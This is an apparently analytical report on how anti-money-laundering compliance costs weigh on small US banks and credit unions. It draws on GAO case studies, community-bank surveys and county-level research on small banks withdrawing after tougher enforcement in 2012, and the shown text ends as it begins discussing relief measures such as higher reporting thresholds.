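The same small credit union, B, spent heavily on checking its records against FinCEN's lists of people and firms under investigation. FinCEN sent out 28 of these lists in 2018. Ten of the institutions searched their records with software, in most cases in an hour or less per list. Small credit union B looked up each name by hand, which took about eight hours per list, or about 224 hours over the year. The searches cost it $4,562, almost a third of its whole compliance bill, while small credit union A, which was about the same size, spent $85.

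Funds transfers show the same effect at somewhat larger banks. Employees at the two large community banks verified the required details of about 6,300 and 5,000 transfers by hand, at around $3 each. This work made up more than an eighth of each bank's compliance cost. The three largest banks mostly automated the work and spent almost nothing on staff time for it, though two of them handled more than a million transfers each.

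Automation replaces a per-transaction cost with one the bank pays in advance. Ten of the 11 institutions bought specialised BSA software, paying from about $1,000 to $3.4 million a year. Small community bank A paid about $7,200 for a monitoring system that flags activity outside set rules. The large bank paid about $33,000 for one that also compares a customer's activity with their own history and with that of similar customers.

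Whether software pays for itself depends on how much labour it saves. The two small community banks had similar assets and similar numbers of staff and new accounts. Bank A spent $15,726 on all its compliance software and $7,989 on staff and outside help for suspicious activity reporting. Bank B spent nothing on software and $35,547 on suspicious activity reporting. Bank A's total compliance cost was little more than half of bank B's. The comparison covers only two banks, and bank B had two unusually long investigations, but it suggests software can be worthwhile even for a bank with fewer than 50 employees.

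### Fixed and variable costs at two banks

A simple formula separates the effect of size from the rest. A bank's yearly compliance cost is

C = F + v × n

where F is the fixed cost, v is the variable cost per customer and n is the number of customers. Dividing by noninterest expense, E, gives the share of operating costs that compliance takes:

C / E = F / E + (v × n) / E

If operating costs grow in proportion to the number of customers, and F and v stay constant, only the first term shrinks as the bank grows.

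GAO's cost items can be roughly divided into fixed and variable, though GAO does not do this itself. A bank has to pay for controls, testing, list searches and software even in a year when it gains no customers, so these belong in F. The costs of due diligence, reports, training and record-keeping grow with the business, so they belong in v × n. The number of new accounts can stand in for the number of customers. GAO gives only ranges for new accounts, to keep the banks anonymous. The range is 501 to 1,000 at small community bank A and 5,001 to 10,000 at the large bank, and the table uses the midpoints. Each bank's noninterest expense is calculated from its total compliance cost and the published percentage of noninterest expense which that cost represents.

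| | Small community bank A | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | $388 | $5,133 |
| Independent testing | $2,309 | $34,835 |
| List searches | $575 | $622 |
| Software | $15,726 | $52,570 |
| **Fixed cost, F** | **$18,998** | **$93,160** |
| New accounts, n | about 750 | about 7,500 |
| Variable cost per new account, v | about $32 | about $45 |
| **Variable cost, v × n** | **$23,858** | **$341,221** |
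| **Total cost, C** | **$42,856** | **$434,381** |
| Noninterest expense, E | about $3.3m | about $62m |
| F / E | 0.58% | 0.15% |
| (v × n) / E | 0.72% | 0.55% |
| C / E | 1.3% | 0.7% |

On these midpoints, the large bank had ten times as many new accounts and spent ten times as much, so each bank spent about $57 or $58 per new account. Fixed costs per account were half as high at the large bank, but its variable costs per account were higher. It filed more SARs for its size, for one thing. (The ranges are wide enough that it could have opened anywhere from five to twenty times as many accounts.)

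Compliance was still a lighter burden on the large bank, because its operating costs were about 19 times those of the small one. Compliance's share of noninterest expense was 0.6 percentage points lower at the large bank, and fixed costs account for about 0.43 points of that difference. This result does not depend on the guess about the number of accounts.

The large bank's fixed costs were nearly five times as high as the small bank's. Of the four items in F, only the list searches cost about the same at both. Testing cost 15 times as much at the large bank because an auditor has more products, branches and systems to examine. At very large bank B, the same items came to about $4.2 million, roughly 45 times the large bank's figure, while noninterest expense was only about 35 times as high. F is therefore better understood as the cost of running a programme for a bank of a given complexity.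 It jumps when the bank needs full-time staff for its controls, its own audit team or a more sophisticated monitoring system, but does not grow with each extra customer.

Applied to all 11 institutions, the same division puts fixed items at between 0.06 and 0.20 percent of noninterest expense at the three largest banks, and between 0.13 and 1.7 percent at the other eight. But variable costs often took a larger share at the small institutions too. They were about 2.1 percent of noninterest expense at small community bank B, against roughly half a percent at each of the three largest banks. This is partly because the division treats all staff time on monitoring as variable. An employee who reads the daily printouts at a small bank spends about as long on them whether or not they contain anything suspicious, so some of that time is really a fixed cost.

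### Low bills at the smallest institutions

The smallest institutions spend very little on compliance in absolute terms. Small credit union B spent $14,339 in the year, or about $1,200 a month. This covered opening accounts, searching the 28 lists, testing its programme, training seven people, and filing one SAR and five CTRs. Small credit union A spent $16,163. Compliance made up about 2 percent of each credit union's operating costs, but if either had automated everything and halved its bill, it would have saved less than the cost of a part-time employee.

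The GAO study shows that a very small institution can run a programme with all the required parts for about $15,000 a year. However, GAO did not assess the quality of the programmes, and a clean enforcement record may mean only that examiners found nothing serious. The study therefore does not show whether a low-spending programme complies well or how much crime it would miss.

A bank can also keep its costs down by avoiding customers who would raise them. All but the largest of the 11 institutions said they limited their products, customers or locations partly for this reason. At least six did not offer accounts to money services businesses, and five either did not offer online banking or did not let customers open accounts online. Only large credit union A charged a fee to recover compliance costs, a monthly one for money services businesses. One small community bank decided not to open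 a branch near a college campus because of the risk and expense of monitoring its many international students. The income the branch might have earned is an indirect cost of compliance that the bank's total does not include.

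## How much heavier is the burden on small banks?

AML compliance takes up roughly two to three times as large a share of operating costs at the smallest American banks as at banks with assets above $1 billion. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of community banks, which cover hundreds of banks, compared with 11 in GAO's study. But the surveys measure the cost of all regulation together, so the AML part has to be estimated separately. LexisNexis Risk Solutions has published a tenfold gap, which does not apply to ordinary banks.

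### What community banks report

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of the state officials who license and oversee banks, has surveyed community banks with assets of up to $10 billion every year since 2014. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses the surveys from 2015 to 2024 to compare the smallest quarter of responding banks with the largest quarter. Between 370 and 606 banks responded each year, about a tenth of all American commercial banks. In 2024, banks in the smallest quarter each had assets below $188 million, and those in the largest quarter had more than $922 million.

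CSBS asked bankers to estimate how much of their spending in five categories went to complying with regulation. The table shows the lowest and highest yearly averages.

| Category of spending | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 3.8–8.2 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 5.7–10.5 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 5.7–17.0 |
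| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 19.8–34.0 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 0.2–10.5 |

Staff account for most of what community banks spend on compliance, so the gap in the share of payroll devoted to compliance matters most. That gap between the smallest and largest banks was widest in 2019, at 8.2 percentage points. The smallest banks' share never exceeded 15.5 percent, so the largest banks' share that year was at most 7.3 percent. The smallest banks therefore devoted more than twice as large a share of payroll to compliance. By the same reasoning, their share was about one and a half times as large in 2023, when the gap was narrowest.

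The smallest banks reported higher shares in every category and every year, but for legal costs the difference was statistically significant only in 2017. In 2018 it was 0.2 points. One possible reason is that banks tend to hire outside lawyers for particular problems, which would make legal work more of a variable cost than the annual audit every bank needs.

The gap between small and large banks in compliance's share of spending is widest for consulting, but that share is a poor measure of the burden. Suppose a small bank spends $20,000 a year on consultants, including $11,000 for compliance. A bank ten times its size spends $500,000, including $125,000 for compliance, with the rest going to new technology and a planned merger. Compliance takes 55 percent of the small bank's consulting budget and 25 percent of the larger bank's, even though the larger bank spends slightly more on compliance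 consultants relative to its size. The smallest banks' percentages may be high partly because they seldom hire consultants for anything else.

Siems's comparison also does not adjust for differences in the banks' business. The smallest banks in the surveys lend far more to farmers, and the largest lend more against commercial property, so some of the difference in compliance costs could come from the kind of lending rather than from size.

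### Compliance as a share of all operating costs

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) uses some of the same surveys to compare compliance spending in 2014 with total noninterest expense, which avoids the problem with the consulting figures. Banks with assets under $100 million spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 percent of their noninterest expense. Banks with assets of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent. The burden was therefore three times as heavy on the smallest banks. Legal costs were again the exception, taking about the same share of noninterest expense at banks of every size.

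The gap was smaller in the bank's 2018 study, which combined three years of surveys covering nearly 1,100 banks. According to Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest*, compliance costs averaged almost 10 percent of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million in assets and about 5 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* puts the average for all the banks at 5.5 percent in 2014, just over 8 percent in 2015 and 7.7 percent in 2016. New mortgage rules probably explain part of the 2015 increase, but costs at the same banks are unlikely to have risen by almost half in a year. A different set of banks answered each survey, and they may have read the questions differently.

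Larger banks' relatively lower costs do not seem to come from weaker compliance. The St. Louis economists used confidential ratings in which examiners assess how well a bank's management controls risk and follows the law. They found no sign that performance fell as banks got larger. If anything, larger banks were more likely to have the highest rating. In the 2018 study, higher spending also did not go with better ratings among banks of similar size. Among banks with less than $100 million in assets, the best-rated ones spent relatively less than the others. These ratings cover management in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AML work.

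### How reliable the surveys are

All these figures depend on bankers' own estimates, some of which are hard to make. A loan officer may spend part of an hour filling in compliance forms and the rest winning business. At a small bank, the chief executive may do some of the compliance work, and banks differ on whether they count that time. Siems and Ross acknowledge in *Too Small to Scale* that a task one banker calls compliance may be ordinary operations to another.

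Bankers also have a reason to estimate high, since they would like lighter regulation. If they all exaggerate to the same degree, the totals are too high but the ratio between small and large banks is still right; it is too high only if small banks exaggerate more. The St. Louis economists list this as a possible source of bias, along with the chance that the responding banks do not represent the industry. They could use only 469 of the 974 responses to their first survey, and those they dropped included banks that reported no compliance costs.

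CSBS argues for lighter rules. Its president, Brandon Millhorn, warned in 2025 against letting AML rules become a "strict liability straitjacket" for community banks, as American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern* (2025) reports. CSBS's publicity sometimes claims more than its data support. For example, Siems and Ross put compliance at a fifth or more of what the smallest banks spend on data processing and staff, but the personnel share in Siems's own paper never exceeds 15.5 percent.

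In the 2025 survey, banks attributed slightly more than a quarter of their consulting costs to compliance (CSBS 2025), which is hard to reconcile with earlier results. In the previous ten surveys, the average share was never below 49 percent for the smallest quarter of banks or below 18.8 percent for the largest quarter. If those minimums still held, the overall average could be about 26 percent only if the middle half of banks reported lower shares than the largest banks did. Either the answers changed sharply in one year or CSBS calculated the average differently.

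These caveats don't cast doubt on the gap itself, though its exact size is much less certain. The gap appears every year in four of the five categories, and GAO's case studies show a similar pattern.

### Isolating the AML part

Banks in the 2025 CSBS survey attributed 25 percent of their compliance costs to AML rules. Only safety and soundness rules, which are meant to keep banks from failing, took more, at 27 percent. The 268 banks that answered chose to take part and came from 32 states, and CSBS did not test whether they were representative. (The key findings listed in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* for 2026 concern other matters, such as interest margins, cybersecurity and the use of AI.)

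Multiplying the St. Louis figures by 25 percent gives a rough estimate of AML costs alone, which can be set beside GAO's direct measurements.

| Source | Smaller institutions | Larger institutions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed, 2014 costs | under $100m: 2.2% | $1–10bn: 0.7% | 3.0 |
| Banking Exchange, 2014–16 costs | under $100m: about 2.5% | $1–10bn: about 1.3% | about 2 |
| GAO, 2018 costs | three smallest: 2% | three largest: 0.6% | 3.3 |

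All the percentages are shares of noninterest expense. If AML made up only 22 percent of compliance costs in the earlier years, the figures in the middle row would fall to 2.2 and 1.1 percent, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

The estimates agree most closely for small institutions, where three of them fall between 2 and 2.5 percent. For larger ones, the first row matches GAO's "large bank", which had assets between $1.1 billion and $5 billion and spent 0.7 percent. The dollar amounts are also close. That bank spent $434,381 on AML compliance, about 24 percent of the $1.8 million that banks in its size group spent on all compliance in 2014, according to the St. Louis economists. The match may be partly luck, since GAO studied only one bank of that size. The first two rows also overlap because both include the 2014 survey.

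The calculation assumes that AML takes the same share of compliance costs at banks of every size. It may well take a larger share at small banks, because other rules often spare them. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* counts 14 major rules that bank regulators issued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Of these, 13 exempt small banks or reduce the cost for them. The report cites this in response to the complaint that regulation ignores the difference between small and large banks. It also distinguishes a burden from an undue burden, which exists only if a rule costs more than it is worth or if a cheaper rule would work as well.

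The first argument is weaker for AML rules, because a small bank has the same basic duties as a large one, even though it may simplify its compliance programme. Exemptions from other rules do not make the surveys overstate the gap either, because those exemptions were already in force when the banks responded. The distinction between a burden and an undue burden does apply. AML rules may be worth having even if a small bank pays three times as much in proportion, but surveys of costs cannot settle whether they are.

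Some later papers credit the St. Louis Fed with finding an eightfold gap in AML costs. Its 2016 article reports a threefold gap and published accounts of its 2018 study give a twofold gap, but both figures cover the costs of all regulation. An eightfold AML gap would also be hard to reconcile with these figures. If total compliance costs are twice as heavy at the smallest banks as at the largest community banks, AML's share of those costs would have to be four times as large at the smallest banks, for example 40 percent compared with 10 percent. So large a difference is unlikely, and GAO's averages do not suggest anything close to an eightfold gap.

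Another approach is to track small banks' costs as AML duties grow. Siems summarises a 2016 study by Cyree, who followed bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014 and looked for changes in profits, costs and productivity after three major laws. Costs rose modestly after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which expanded AML duties. The changes were much larger after Dodd-Frank. Banks hired more staff, paid more in salaries, made fewer loans per employee and earned less on their assets before tax.

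Cyree's method does not depend on bankers' opinions of regulation, so it is a useful check on the surveys. But it also picks up the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, including recessions and other new rules. It covers only smaller banks, so it cannot show whether the PATRIOT Act cost them more than it cost large ones. A modest rise is consistent with the CSBS finding that AML makes up about a quarter of the compliance burden.

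### The LexisNexis ratio

In its 2018 American survey, LexisNexis Risk Solutions reported that AML compliance cost smaller firms up to 0.83 percent of their total assets and larger firms up to 0.08 percent. It attributed the tenfold difference to overheads that firms of any size need. *Technology Takes Edge Off AML Costs* (Knutson, 2019) reported a figure of 0.85 percent for smaller firms a year later.

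To compare this with the other evidence, shares of operating costs have to become shares of assets:

AML cost / assets = (AML cost / noninterest expense) × (noninterest expense / assets)

A small bank with noninterest expense equal to 3 percent of its assets might spend 2 percent of that expense on AML compliance. Its AML cost would then be 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06 percent of assets. The LexisNexis figure is about 14 times as high.

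GAO's case studies give a similar answer. GAO published only a range for each institution's assets, so the shares are ranges too.

| Institution | AML cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| Small community bank A | 0.02–0.04% |
| Small community bank B | 0.04–0.08% |
| Large credit union A | 0.12–0.23% |
| Large bank | 0.01–0.04% |
| Very large bank B | 0.015–0.03% |

The LexisNexis figure of 0.83 percent is at least ten times too high for the two small community banks. Small community bank A spent $42,856 on AML compliance. To reach 0.83 percent, it would have had to spend at least $840,000, about a quarter of its noninterest expense. Even large credit union A, which had by far the heaviest AML burden in the sample, spent less than a third of what the LexisNexis percentage implies.

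The LexisNexis figure for larger firms is also higher than GAO's, at roughly three to five times what very large bank B spent relative to its assets. The overstatement is much greater for small firms, so the LexisNexis ratio shows a tenfold gap between small and larger firms, while GAO's data suggest a far narrower one.

LexisNexis estimated that American firms with less than $10 billion in assets spent $12.3 billion on AML compliance in 2018. CSBS, summarising the St. Louis study, put spending on all regulation by community banks under the same size limit at $5.4 billion in 2016. If AML compliance made up a quarter of that, it came to about $1.4 billion. Other kinds of firm would then have to account for nearly all the rest of the LexisNexis total.

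Much of the difference probably comes from the firms in the LexisNexis survey that are not banks. An asset manager can look after billions of dollars for clients while owning few assets itself. If it reports only its own assets, a normal compliance budget will be a very large share of them.

The small firms in the survey also had much larger compliance departments than an ordinary community bank. In its 2020 global report, LexisNexis reported an average of 38 full-time compliance employees at firms with less than $10 billion in assets, while small community bank A had fewer than 50 employees in total. LexisNexis recruited people who make decisions about financial crime compliance, and a bank where one person does that work part-time is less likely to appear in its sample.

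"Up to" also means that the figure is the top of a range, so the average must be lower. The average small American firm spent $1.5 million on compliance, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *North American Financial Services Firms Spend More than $31.5 Billion a Year* (2019). That equals 0.83 percent of assets for a firm with about $180 million in assets, but 0.075 percent for a firm with $2 billion, which LexisNexis also counts as small.

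LexisNexis used the same $10 billion dividing line for firms in Malaysia. Smaller firms spent an average of 0.14 percent of their assets on AML compliance, twice the 0.07 percent that larger firms spent, Malay Mail (2019) reported. The American bank surveys show a similar gap.

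## Have these costs pushed small banks to merge or withdraw?

The number of commercial banks in the United States fell by more than a quarter between 2015 and 2024, from 5,338 to 3,914 by the count in Siems's paper, after decades of decline. AML costs may have contributed, but no study has shown that they caused a wave of mergers. There is better evidence of a smaller effect. After the authorities toughened AML enforcement in 2012, small banks lost ground to large ones in the counties most exposed to drug money.

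The number of banks fell after the 2008 financial crisis mainly because few new ones opened. McCord and Prescott (2014) report in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry* that the number fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2013, with the largest proportional decline among banks with less than $100 million in assets. Banks were failing or selling at about the same rate as before the crisis, and the lack of new banks accounted for about two-thirds of the decline. In *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015) found that about 100 banks a year had opened since 1990, but only about three a year from 2010. Only one, the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania, opened in 2013.

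New bank openings have hardly recovered. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports an average of fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006. The total number of banks fell by about 158 a year between 2015 and 2024. If 100 banks had opened each year instead of seven, and all had survived, the total would have fallen by about 65 a year.

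Compliance costs could therefore reduce the number of banks by leading owners to sell or by deterring people from starting new ones. They could also lead a small bank to leave some places while staying in business elsewhere, and researchers have measured this effect best.

### Comparing counties before and after 2012

Ağca and colleagues studied what happened after AML enforcement became much tougher in late 2012. That November, First Bank of Delaware, a regional bank, lost its charter because of AML failures. In December, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle money-laundering charges. FinCEN also set up a separate enforcement division that year. About half of AML enforcement actions between 2002 and 2011 involved a fine, compared with about 90 percent between 2012 and 2015. Banks responded by hiring more compliance employees, including 4,000 at JPMorgan and 3,000 at HSBC.

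The tougher enforcement applied across the country, so there was no unaffected group of banks for comparison. The researchers instead compared counties where it probably mattered more with those where it probably mattered less. They separated the two groups using the White House's list of High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, which in 2012 covered about 17 percent of counties. These counties had 53 percent of the country's bank branches but accounted for 74 percent of its suspicious activity reports.

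The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in exposed counties) − (change in other counties)

Suppose small banks had 1,000 branches in exposed counties and 1,000 in other counties in 2012, and by 2016 they had 930 in the exposed counties and 960 in the others. That is a drop of 7 percent in the exposed counties and 4 percent in the others, so the estimated effect is a 3-percentage-point drop. Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as the spread of mobile banking.

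This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the tougher enforcement. Nobody can check that directly, but earlier trends support it. Deposits and branches per person had grown at similar rates in both groups over the four years before 2012, and large banks' share of branches had followed a similar path in both since 2006. The main data run from 2010 to 2016.

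The researchers observed the small banks' retreat directly but inferred that AML costs caused it. In a 2015 survey of community banks, those with more of their deposits in exposed counties spent more on compliance staff relative to their assets, and the difference was greater for smaller banks. Other expenses showed no such pattern. But the survey covered compliance with all regulation, not just AML rules, and the researchers had no earlier survey data to test whether costs rose after the 2012 change.

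### How far small banks retreated

The total number of branches in exposed counties did not change measurably relative to other counties, but large banks came to own a larger share of them. The number of small-bank branches fell by about 3 percent relative to small-bank branches elsewhere, while the number of large-bank branches rose relative to small banks'. Together, the two estimates suggest that large banks' branches increased by about 1 to 3 percent relative to other counties. Most of the change took place within two years.

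The researchers defined a large bank as one in the top 1 percent by deposits with at least 100 branches and counted every other bank as small, so the small group includes regional banks much bigger than an ordinary community bank. They also tried a dividing line of $1 billion in assets and ran several other checks.

| Version of the comparison | Change in small banks' branches | Statistically significant? |
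|---|---|---|
| Main version | −2.6 to −2.8% | Yes |
| Large banks defined as those above $1 billion in assets | −3.4 to −4.4% | Yes, one estimate only weakly |
| Only neighbouring counties as the comparison | −4.0 to −4.3% | Yes |
| Without counties where house prices rose fastest | −3.7 to −4.0% | Weakly |
| Measure of proportional change that allows for entry and exit | −5.3 to −5.9% | Yes |
| Exposed counties matched with similar ones in the same state | −1.5 to −2.4% | No |

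The percentages are approximate, and each range covers two versions of the statistical model.

The deposit results are consistent with a few small banks leaving exposed counties and little change at the others. The main estimates for small banks, −0.39 and −0.32, do not necessarily mean that these banks lost around a third of their deposits in those counties, because the data include banks that left a county altogether. On the mathematical scale the researchers used, a typical bank's drop to zero counts as a fall of about 11. If 3 percent of small banks left a county and the rest kept all their deposits, the average would fall by 0.03 × 11, or 0.33. On the proportional measure, deposits fell by between 4 and 5 percent.

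The main reason for caution is that the small banks' retreat was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared exposed counties only with others of similar population, income and education. Large banks still gained deposits relative to small ones. Exposed counties typically have about six times as many people as the others, and more of their residents have degrees, so large banks may have been expanding there for reasons unrelated to money laundering. The matching left only 264 of more than 500 exposed counties, and a smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect. But part of the main finding may also reflect growth in cities.

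GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) found that counties with a higher risk of money laundering were more likely to lose branches, whereas Ağca and colleagues found no relative change in the total. GAO used a different measure of risk and examined which counties lost branches, rather than how a county's total changed after 2012. It also found that urban, younger and richer counties were more likely to lose branches. Along the border with Mexico, where GAO expected AML risk to matter most, branch numbers had fallen since 2012 at a pace similar to the national one.

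Banks can also withdraw by turning customers away, without closing a branch. From a survey covering 2014 to 2016, GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks operating near the Mexican border (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts for reasons related to AML risk. The same proportion had refused or limited accounts for high-risk customers because they attracted more attention from regulators. These figures cover border banks of every size, so they do not show whether small banks were more likely to turn customers away.

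### Lost branches and lost banks

The number of banks falls when a bank fails, merges or gives up its charter, but not when it closes a branch. Ağca and colleagues checked failures and acquisitions separately and found that they followed similar patterns in exposed and other counties between 2010 and 2018. The shift they found was therefore in market share, with small banks ending up with a smaller share of the branches in exposed counties.

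AML costs could still have persuaded some owners to sell. A buyer takes over a whole bank, including branches both inside and outside the exposed counties, so comparing counties could miss part of the effect. But attributing mergers to AML rules would require other evidence.

The study also cannot show how much of the national decline in small banks came from AML rules. In the example above, small banks closed 4 percent of their branches in the less exposed counties. The calculation subtracts those closures whether tougher enforcement caused all of them or none, so adding up the relative losses in exposed counties would not give a national total.

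### Other reasons for the decline

Changes in the law explain much of the long decline in bank numbers. Some states once restricted a bank to a single office or a small area, which left the country with many more banks than it would otherwise have had. In 1994, Congress passed a law allowing nationwide interstate banking. Adams and Gramlich (2014) note in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that mergers increased as bank holding companies bought banks in neighbouring states. By 2015, banks had had two decades to merge under the 1994 law, so it explains the earlier decline better than the recent one.

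Adams and Gramlich also tried to explain why so few new banks opened after the financial crisis. Using data from 1976 to 2013, they estimated how likely a new bank was to open in each county, given the interest rate, the local population, incomes and other conditions. They added a variable for each major banking law, which switched on when the law took effect and stayed on.

The paper's main model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. With 2013 economic conditions but no effect from post-crisis regulation, it predicts 34. Economic conditions alone would therefore have reduced the number of new banks by 75 percent.

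The researchers then did the reverse, keeping the healthy economy of 2006 and switching on the variable for the years from 2010. The prediction fell to 9, a drop of 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could have deterred the same founders. The 2010 variable also captures everything else that changed around then, including attitudes to risk. Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone could have accounted for between none and 93 percent of the decline.

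The 75 percent estimate depends on an assumption about interest rates. When the researchers assumed that a one-percentage-point fall in rates always has the same effect, economic conditions explained 52 percent of the decline in the model using data from 1999 onward and 31 percent in the model using data from 1976 onward. They treated these figures as lower limits.

Low interest rates are a plausible cause of the decline in new bank openings, but probably not the main one. Low rates can squeeze a new bank because it has no older loans at higher rates. The gap between what new banks earned and paid in interest had a correlation of 0.92 with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, compared with 0.27 for banks with more than $1 billion in assets. But openings did not recover when rates rose. Only nine new banks opened in 2023, although the policy rate passed 5 percent that year and community banks'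 operating income had risen markedly.

Jones and colleagues therefore give more weight to technology. A new bank could once open in a town where no competitor had an office. Online and mobile banking let established banks serve that town from a distance, and they can spread the cost of their systems over many more customers. In their model, which uses national data from 1960 to 2023, investment in information technology reduced the number of new banks more than any other factor. People leaving rural areas also reduced it.

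On these estimates, lighter regulation would add few banks. In one passage, the article estimates that substantially reducing both regulation and the capital a new bank needs would add 13 new banks a year; in another, it estimates five or six. Either increase would leave the number of new banks far below the earlier average of 185 a year.

However, spending on information technology rose over the same decades in which compliance duties accumulated, so some of the effect the model attributes to technology may come from other long-term changes. The model also measures regulation by the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal of rules and notices, which covers the whole economy. A costly AML rule might add only a few pages to it.

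Adams and Gramlich come closest to estimating the effect of AML rules directly, by including a variable for the AML law that Congress passed in 2001. After the law took effect, fewer new banks opened than economic conditions would predict. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of the 2010 variable. But the 2001 variable also reflects any other lasting change from that year, so the result is weak evidence about the law itself.

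The direct cost of an AML programme is also small compared with the capital needed to start a bank. In 2010, state regulators reported that a new bank typically needed between $1 million and $30 million in initial capital, depending on the state, with a median of $7.5 million. Small community bank A in the GAO case studies spent about $43,000 on AML compliance in 2018. A cost of that size could change a close decision about whether to open a bank, but it is unlikely to explain why the number of new banks fell from more than 100 a year to almost none.

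### Why bankers say they sell

Bankers give regulation a larger role. Banking Exchange reports that in the latest survey used for the St. Louis Fed's 2018 study, 85 percent of bankers said regulatory costs were important in considering acquisition offers. This is the most direct evidence on mergers because it comes from the people who make the decision.

The survey is still a poor measure of how many banks sold because of AML rules. Its question covered all regulation, and AML accounts for only about a quarter of community banks' compliance costs. A banker who called those costs important would not necessarily have refused the offer without them, and might also have called the price, the lack of a successor or the need for new software important. The survey also reached only banks still operating, so it missed owners who had already sold.

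A rough calculation shows how much a buyer might save. Consider a bank with $100 million in assets, $3 million a year in noninterest expense and a profit of $1 million. That profit is 1 percent of assets, which is within the usual range for the smallest banks in Siems's data. Suppose a larger bank buys it and reduces its compliance costs to the proportion found at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets. Using the St. Louis Fed's figures for 2014, the savings would be:

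- all regulation: (8.7% − 2.9%) × $3 million = $174,000 a year
- AML only: (2.2% − 0.7%) × $3 million = $45,000 a year

The saving on all regulation equals about 17 percent of the small bank's profit, which could well affect a decision to sell. The saving on AML is less than 5 percent. The 2.2 and 0.7 percent figures are estimates, but AML costs would have to be several times higher before they alone gave most owners a reason to sell.

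This calculation excludes the risk of enforcement, which cost surveys do not measure. A small bank that lost its charter, as First Bank of Delaware did, would lose far more than $45,000 a year. Fear of such a loss may explain why small banks withdrew from exposed counties even though their measured AML costs were modest.

Siems and Ross call regulation a significant contributor to the decline of small banks, though "not the only culprit." Siems is more cautious in his own paper, which reviews studies that link compliance costs to consolidation but says that more research is needed to establish cause and effect.

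### What happened to borrowers

If small banks withdraw, their customers may lose loan officers who know them, as well as a convenient branch. An officer who has known a shop owner for years can judge whether the owner is reliable, even if the shop's accounts look weak. Economists call this kind of knowledge soft information, and lending that depends on it relationship lending. Large banks rely more on credit scores, formal accounts and collateral, so a sound business with poor records may find it harder to borrow from them. Some of the research Siems reviews concludes that rural and underserved areas suffer most when small banks disappear.

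Ağca and colleagues found little sign of such harm in the exposed counties, where total lending did not fall relative to other counties. Large banks increased the number of their small-business loans there by about 14 percent relative to small banks and other counties. The increase came from loans below $100,000 and was only weakly significant. The value of the loans rose by a similar percentage, but that estimate was not statistically significant. Large banks also made about 15 to 20 percent more home loans, and the evidence for this is stronger.

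The small-business figures come from reports under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in the poorer parts of the areas they serve. Most small banks are exempt from reporting, so the county totals could miss a fall in their lending. County totals for federally guaranteed small-business loans, which come from a separate source, did not change measurably either. But relationship lending matters most for borrowers who do not fit a standard programme, and none of these totals shows whether a business that lost its local lender found another.

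The number of business establishments rose by about 1 percent in exposed counties relative to others, with the growth among those that had fewer than 100 employees. Asking prices for houses also rose by about 5 percent, and an index of home values rose by just under 2 percent. Mortgage delinquencies did not increase, so large banks do not seem to have expanded by making riskier home loans.

The researchers suggest that large banks may have been better at some kinds of lending, and that the small banks that withdrew may have been less efficient or had weaker controls. Their data give little support to the second explanation, because small banks that had been less profitable or held less capital before 2012 were not clearly more likely to disappear afterwards. However, the researchers could not measure the quality of the banks' management or controls with these data.

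The employment results are less clearly an improvement. Total employment and wages did not change measurably. Among establishments with 20 to 99 employees, the number rose by about 2 percent but employment fell by roughly 14 percent, a weakly significant result. The researchers suggest that new businesses started small, but that can hardly explain such a large drop within one size band. House prices may instead have risen because populous counties recovered faster from the housing crash, which would also have attracted large banks. The shift towards large banks remained when the researchers excluded the strongest housing markets, so a housing boom is unlikely to explain all of it.

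Another possibility is that criminals moved money out of banks and into property. The researchers could not separate legal from illegal purchases, but prices tended to rise more in the poorer parts of exposed counties, where they would not expect launderers to buy expensive homes.

AML rules can also reduce lending by reducing banks' deposits. Slutzky and Williams found in *Drug money and bank lending* that new controls in Colombia reduced deposits in drug-trafficking areas, and that the banks which lost those deposits lent less in other areas.

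The American results are also weak evidence about remote places, because the typical exposed county had about 120,000 residents, compared with about 20,000 in the typical county outside the list. The gains in small establishments were larger in exposed counties that started with fewer bank branches, which is mildly encouraging. Even so, a large bank that already has branches in an area can take over customers that a small bank gives up, whereas a farming county whose only bank closes may have no other lender nearby.

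## What has been done to lighten the load on small institutions?

Since 2018, American regulators and members of Congress have tried or proposed five kinds of relief: higher reporting thresholds, shared compliance staff, lighter examinations, fewer repeated checks on company owners, and more flexible compliance programmes. The savings that can be estimated are usually small, because the measures cut work that cost little. The measures most likely to save a small bank a substantial amount have the least evidence to support them.

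### Higher reporting thresholds

Some industry associations want to raise the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) and the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports (SARs). According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, banks would have filed 65 percent fewer CTRs and 21 percent fewer SARs in 2018 if both thresholds had been twice as high.

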